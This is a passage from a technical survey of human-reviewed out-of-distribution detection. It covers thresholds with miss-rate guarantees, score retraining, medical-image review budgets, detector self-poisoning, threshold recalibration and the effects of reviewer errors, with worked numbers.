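2. An expert labels each flagged input as known or unknown. Once some inputs fall below the threshold, the expert also labels a random share $p$ of those.
3. For each candidate threshold, the system estimates the miss rate from the scores of the confirmed unknowns, counting those from the audit $1/p$ times.
4. It adds a confidence margin to each estimate.
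5. It picks the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is no more than the target. If no threshold qualifies, it keeps flagging everything.

An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow for the fourth step. It holds for one look at the data, whereas this system looks again after every answer and compares many thresholds each time. While experts are still reviewing everything, the margin is

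$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3}{N}\left[2\ln\ln\frac{3N}{2} + \ln\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of confirmed unknowns, $L$ the number of candidate thresholds, and $\delta$ the chance of failure the operator accepts. Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true miss rate stays at or below the target at all times after reviewers have confirmed a minimum number of unknowns.

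This is a guarantee about misses, which conformal p-values can't provide. It requires the distribution of unknown inputs to stay the same. A change in the known inputs or the base rate affects the length of the queue but not the safe threshold.

The proven margin is very conservative. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and $\delta = 0.2$, it falls below 5% only after about 17,000 confirmed unknowns. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore used a narrower margin of the same form in their experiments, with constants chosen by simulation. This margin kept the miss rate below the 5% target on simulated scores and on CIFAR-10 images, while a version without a margin exceeded the target. The table shows how long the initial phase lasted on simulated scores with a 5% target.

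| Base rate | Inputs reviewed before the threshold first rose | Unknowns among them | Inputs until the miss rate was within 2.5 points of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 6,500 |

The system needed about 354 confirmed unknowns in every case, so the time it took depended on how often unknowns arrived. At a base rate of 0.1%, people would have to review about 354,000 inputs before the system could accept any without review. At five minutes each, that is 29,500 hours of work. A hospital with 200 scans a day would need almost five years to review that many.

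The queue may stay long even after the start, because a low miss rate brings many false alarms when the scores of known and unknown inputs overlap. In the running example, a 5% miss rate requires a threshold of about 0.36, which raises about 36,000 false alarms a day. The method finds the threshold that meets the target but can't reduce the false alarms that come with it. When unknowns are rare and the review budget is limited, an operator would more realistically set the threshold using known inputs and use the audit to estimate how much the system misses.

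The target also applies to all unknowns together. If 4% of them are cases of a disease that closely resembles a known one, the system could miss all of those cases and still meet a 5% target.

### When the unknown inputs change

Old answers can hide the arrival of a new kind of unknown. After 10,000 easy unknowns, a few hundred difficult ones barely change the estimated miss rate. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also tested a version that uses only the most recent confirmed unknowns, for example the last 5,000 or 10,000. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds the target, the system flags a change in the unknowns.

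A short window reveals a change sooner, but it keeps the margin wide, so the threshold stays lower than necessary. After detecting a change, the system can also discard the old answers and go back to flagging every input. This ended the period of excess misses sooner in the experiments, but an operator would need enough reviewers on call to handle every input.

In the running example, a window of 5,000 confirmed unknowns would cover at least 50 days. A new disease could therefore spread for weeks before the estimate showed that the detector was missing it.

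### Retraining the score as well as the threshold

A better score would allow the same miss rate with fewer false alarms. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) use the confirmed unknowns to learn such a score, training a small two-layer network on the original classifier's embeddings. The training objective rewards accepting known inputs and penalises accepting confirmed unknowns.

The training also produces a threshold, but that threshold isn't guaranteed to meet the target, so ASAT discards it and sets a new one using the confidence-margin method. It adopts the new score only if that score accepts clearly more known inputs than the old one. ASAT trains a new score after every 100 confirmed unknowns at first, and less often later.

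In tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data, ASAT kept the miss rate below 5% as long as the unknowns stayed the same. When it started from the energy score, it eventually accepted over 40% more known inputs than a system that adjusted only the threshold. One input in five was unknown in these tests, so ASAT had plenty of examples to learn from.

A score trained on past unknowns is tuned to them. When the unknowns changed from scenes to other objects, ASAT's miss rate at first exceeded the target by more than the fixed-score system's did. ASAT then recovered and again accepted more known inputs than the fixed-score system.

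The guarantee doesn't cover the version that Yamada and colleagues tested. Their proof requires the system to set each new score's threshold using only answers collected after training that score, because a score usually looks better on the examples it was trained on. The tested version reused the earlier answers and had a narrower margin than the proof requires, so its low miss rates are experimental results.

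Simulated scores show how strongly the target affects the cost. Each row gives the outcome after 100,000 inputs, 20% of them unknown.

| Target miss rate | Inputs reviewed before the threshold first rose | Actual miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 4.2% | 13% |
| 10% | 672 | 9.0% | 6% |
| 20% | 209 | 19.0% | 2% |

Lowering the target from 5% to 1% made the starting period 26 times as long, because the required number of unknowns grows roughly with the inverse square of the target. At the 5% target, total reviews ranged from about 36,000 with a 5% audit to about 60,000 with a 40% audit. The larger audit hardly changed either error rate, so a small audit was the better choice here.

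### Reviewing five medical images in a hundred

*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works within a fixed review budget but does not guarantee a particular miss rate. It was designed for hospitals where physicians can check at most 5% of the images. It keeps the classifier and its novelty score unchanged and adds a correction based on the physicians' answers.

CHILD first finds the boundary that best separates the scores so far into a high group and a low group. It then sends physicians images just on the familiar-looking side of this boundary to review. An unknown image there would narrowly pass as known, so Ye and colleagues expect a review to prevent the most harm in that region.

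The system stores the embedding of each reviewed image in a list of confirmed knowns or a list of confirmed unknowns. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity to any confirmed known, $c_K$, and to any confirmed unknown, $c_U$. With a higher score meaning less familiar, the corrected score is

$$s' = s - 0.08\,\big[(c_K - c_U) + h\big]$$

If at least one of the similarities reaches 0.8, $h$ is 1 when the image is closer to a confirmed known and −1 when it is closer to a confirmed unknown. Otherwise, $h$ is 0. For an image with similarities of 0.6 to a known and 0.9 to an unknown, the score rises by $0.08 \times 1.3 = 0.104$.

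Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on two collections of skin images (ISIC-4 and Skin-40) and two of tissue samples (NCT-CRC and BreakHis). They added it to OODD, a detector that adjusts itself without labels. The table shows miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. The middle column is for a version that used reviewers' answers the same way but chose images for review at random.

| Known classes from | No reviews | 5% reviewed, random images | 5% reviewed, CHILD's choice |
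|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 | 85.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin-40 | 75.7% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| NCT-CRC | 51.3% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| BreakHis | 78.1% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Average | 72.6% | 62.5% | 60.3% |

Most of the average improvement came from ISIC-4 and NCT-CRC, while the other two collections gained about two points or less. Reviewing random images improved detection nearly as much on average as reviewing images near the boundary, and more on NCT-CRC, but on Skin-40 it made detection worse than it was without reviews.

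Random reviews also serve as an audit. CHILD never selects clearly familiar-looking images for review, so a disease that the network completely confuses with a known one goes undetected.

These tests used benchmark labels in place of physicians' answers. Even with perfect answers, the detector missed 60% of unknown images on average. More reviews would probably not have helped much, since reviewing more than 5% brought only a marginal benefit on ISIC-4.

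### Correct answers that make a detector worse

Adding examples to a detector can do harm even when they are labelled correctly. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, studied a detector that looks for defects on factory products. It stores the features of small patches from images of good products and flags an image if one of its patches is far from everything in the store. When a reviewer marks a flagged product as good, the system adds that image's patch features to the store.

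With fully stocked detectors, these corrections significantly improved detection for four of 15 product types and significantly worsened it for four others. When the system added only patches that were farther from the store than the typical patch of a good product, just one type still got worse, and the four that had improved kept most of their improvement.

Reviewers' corrections helped most when the detector started with few images. With ten images of good products per type, corrections improved detection for 12 of the 15 product types and worsened it for none.

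The harm was easy to overlook because detection kept improving on images that had already been reviewed, even for product types where it was getting worse on other images. The system was comparing the reviewed images with stored copies of themselves, so an operator should keep some labelled cases out of the feedback and measure every update on them. The reviewers' answers in this study came from the benchmark's labels, not from factory staff.

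### Detectors that update themselves without labels

Letting the detector label its own examples would take less work than asking reviewers. OODD does this by keeping a store of inputs that look unknown and comparing later inputs with them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, July 2026) showed how such a store can fill up with known inputs.

These detectors add a fixed share of each batch to the store, choosing the inputs that look least familiar. If unknowns arrive in bursts, many batches contain none, and the detectors then add the most unusual known inputs. Other known inputs resemble these, so they start to look unknown and are added too.

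Let $\rho$ be the share of the store that is really known. Balachandran measured how likely the next addition is to be known and found that it follows a straight line, $q(\rho) = u + v\rho$. The share settles where additions have the same composition as the store:

$$\rho^* = \frac{u}{1-v}$$

With $u = 0.05$ and $v = 0.5$, known inputs would make up 10% of the store. The measured values were about 0.05 and 0.95, which put the share close to 100%. In streams with bursts and few unknowns, known inputs did make up more than 90% of the store, often after only a few batches. The average AUROC was 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates, and 0.114 lower in a repetition with new random seeds.

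The remedy is to judge each candidate only against a frozen reserve of inputs that are certain to be known, not against the store, so that one mistaken addition can't make the next more likely. In the main tests, this rule kept known inputs to 11.1% of the store or less.

But at the same false alarm target, a detector that used the clean store caught fewer unknowns than one that used only the original score. These results support leaving the detector unchanged until a person has confirmed the new examples.

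### Thresholds that go out of date

A detector that never updates can raise more false alarms than intended. Balachandran set thresholds on training data for a 10% false alarm rate, but the average rate on new inputs from known classes was 19.4%. Setting the thresholds on separate, current inputs from known classes gave a rate of 10.0%. Part of the gap may come from calibrating on training examples, which tend to look more familiar to the detector than new inputs do, rather than from any change after deployment.

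Balachandran's correction, called CDC, sets the threshold using unlabeled incoming inputs. It estimates an upper limit $\pi_{\text{up}}$ for the share of unknown inputs, then flags at most a share $\alpha(1-\pi_{\text{up}})$ of all inputs. With a target false alarm rate $\alpha$ of 10% and an upper limit of 20%, it flags at most 8%. If 95% of the inputs are actually known, the false alarm rate would be at most 8/95, or 8.4%, even if every flagged input were known. CDC also leaves a small allowance for sampling error.

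In 1,695 tests where the old threshold gave clearly too many false alarms, CDC always kept the false-alarm rate below the 10% target, with an average of 4.2%. It caught about 67% as many unknowns as a threshold set with labelled current data. The guarantee holds only if the limit on the share of unknowns is at least as high as the true share. CDC estimates this limit from unlabelled inputs, which requires an assumption that nobody can check without labels. An operator can instead choose a high limit and accept more missed unknowns.

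### Why unlabelled inputs can't reveal the cause

Some of the loss of detection is unavoidable. Balachandran proved this by describing two situations that produce exactly the same scores. An old threshold that flagged 10% of known inputs might now flag 145 of 1,000 new ones.

- In one situation, all 1,000 inputs are known, and their scores have drifted upward.
- In the other, 950 are known and behave as before, so 95 of them exceed the threshold. The other 50 flagged inputs are unknowns whose scores are spread in the same way as those 95.

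Without labels, a detector has to treat the two situations alike. If the scores have drifted, it may flag at most 100 of the 145 to keep the false alarm rate at 10%. The same rule then catches at most 100/145 of the unknowns in the other situation, or 69%. For a false alarm target $a$ and a base rate $b$, the ceiling is

$$\frac{a}{b + a(1-b)}$$

With a target of 10%, the ceiling is 92% at a base rate of 1%, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. The ceiling limits what a detector is guaranteed to catch in the worst case. The detector can catch more if the unknown inputs score far above the known ones.

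A few human answers can show whether the inputs include unknowns, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. In the situation with unknowns, they make up 34% of the 145 inputs. If a reviewer who recognises them checks ten inputs at random, the chance of finding none is only about 1.5%.

### From confirmed unknowns to a new class

Once reviewers have confirmed several similar unknowns, the developer can add them to the classifier as a new class. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) tested most of the necessary steps on radio signals from drones in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*. Their classifier was trained on 18 types of drone and then received signals from six others.

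The system rejected signals whose Mahalanobis distance from every prototype was too large and collected them in a pool. When the pool was large enough, the system clustered the signals with two standard methods, tried different numbers of clusters, and kept the result with the most compact and best-separated clusters. On average, 92% of the signals in a cluster came from the same type of drone.

The clusters didn't match the types exactly, because two types were each split into two clusters. One split probably occurred because the drone transmits differently when it hovers, records or navigates, and the other perhaps because radio conditions differed. A person who knows drones could merge such clusters, but nobody in the study names or checks them. The study does discard clusters in which too few signals share a type, but outside an experiment a reviewer would have to provide the labels needed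 to do this.

A reviewer can name a cluster quickly. If 92% of its members belong to one type and the reviewer correctly identifies five chosen at random, most of those five will be of that type more than 99% of the time.

Reviewers should also check inputs before they enter the pool. In the running example, 96% of the flagged inputs are known. Clustering them unchecked would mostly produce groups of unusual known inputs, which the developer might mistake for new classes.

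Training the classifier on a new class can make it less accurate on the old ones. When Liu and colleagues trained the drone classifier further on the new types alone, its accuracy on the 18 old types fell to 0%. Including five stored examples of each old type kept that accuracy at 100%, with about 98% on the new types. A system that classifies by the nearest prototype can avoid this training by adding a prototype for the new class instead.

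The threshold also has to be rechecked, because inputs from the new class no longer count as unknown. Suppose a detector has received 100 unknown inputs and missed 5. If 60 of the inputs it caught belong to the new class, it has missed 5 of the remaining 40, or 12.5%. A system with a target miss rate of 5% would have to lower its threshold, even though neither the inputs nor the scores have changed.

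### What happens when reviewers are wrong

Tang et al., Vishwakarma et al., and Yamada et al. all assume the reviewer's answer is correct. Yamada et al. suggest extending their method to unreliable labels in future work.

If reviewers recognise the same share of unknowns among flagged and audited inputs, say 70%, both counts shrink in proportion and the estimated miss rate stays the same. But unflagged unknowns tend to look more like known classes, so reviewers probably recognise a smaller share of them, which would make the system appear safer than it is. In the running example, recognising 70% of flagged unknowns and 40% of audited ones would lower the estimated miss rate from 63% to 49%.

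Reviewers can do far more damage to an audit by mistaking known inputs for unknown ones. If they did this with 2% of the 990 inputs they audit each day, they would record about 20 supposed misses, each of which counts as 100. The estimate would then be about 2,000 misses a day instead of 63, a miss rate of 98%. In a system like that of Vishwakarma and colleagues, such mistakes keep the threshold too low and the queue too long. A second reviewer can prevent most of them by checking only the 20 or so audited inputs that the first reviewer called unknown.

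Mistakes last longer in a system that stores reviewed examples. If a physician labels the first case of a new disease as a known one, the next patients with that disease will look more familiar to CHILD and be less likely to reach a reviewer. One wrong example also matters more in a small store, as Abbas and colleagues point out for detectors that start with only a few images. An operator can limit the damage by recording which answer led to each stored example, so that correcting the answer also removes the example.
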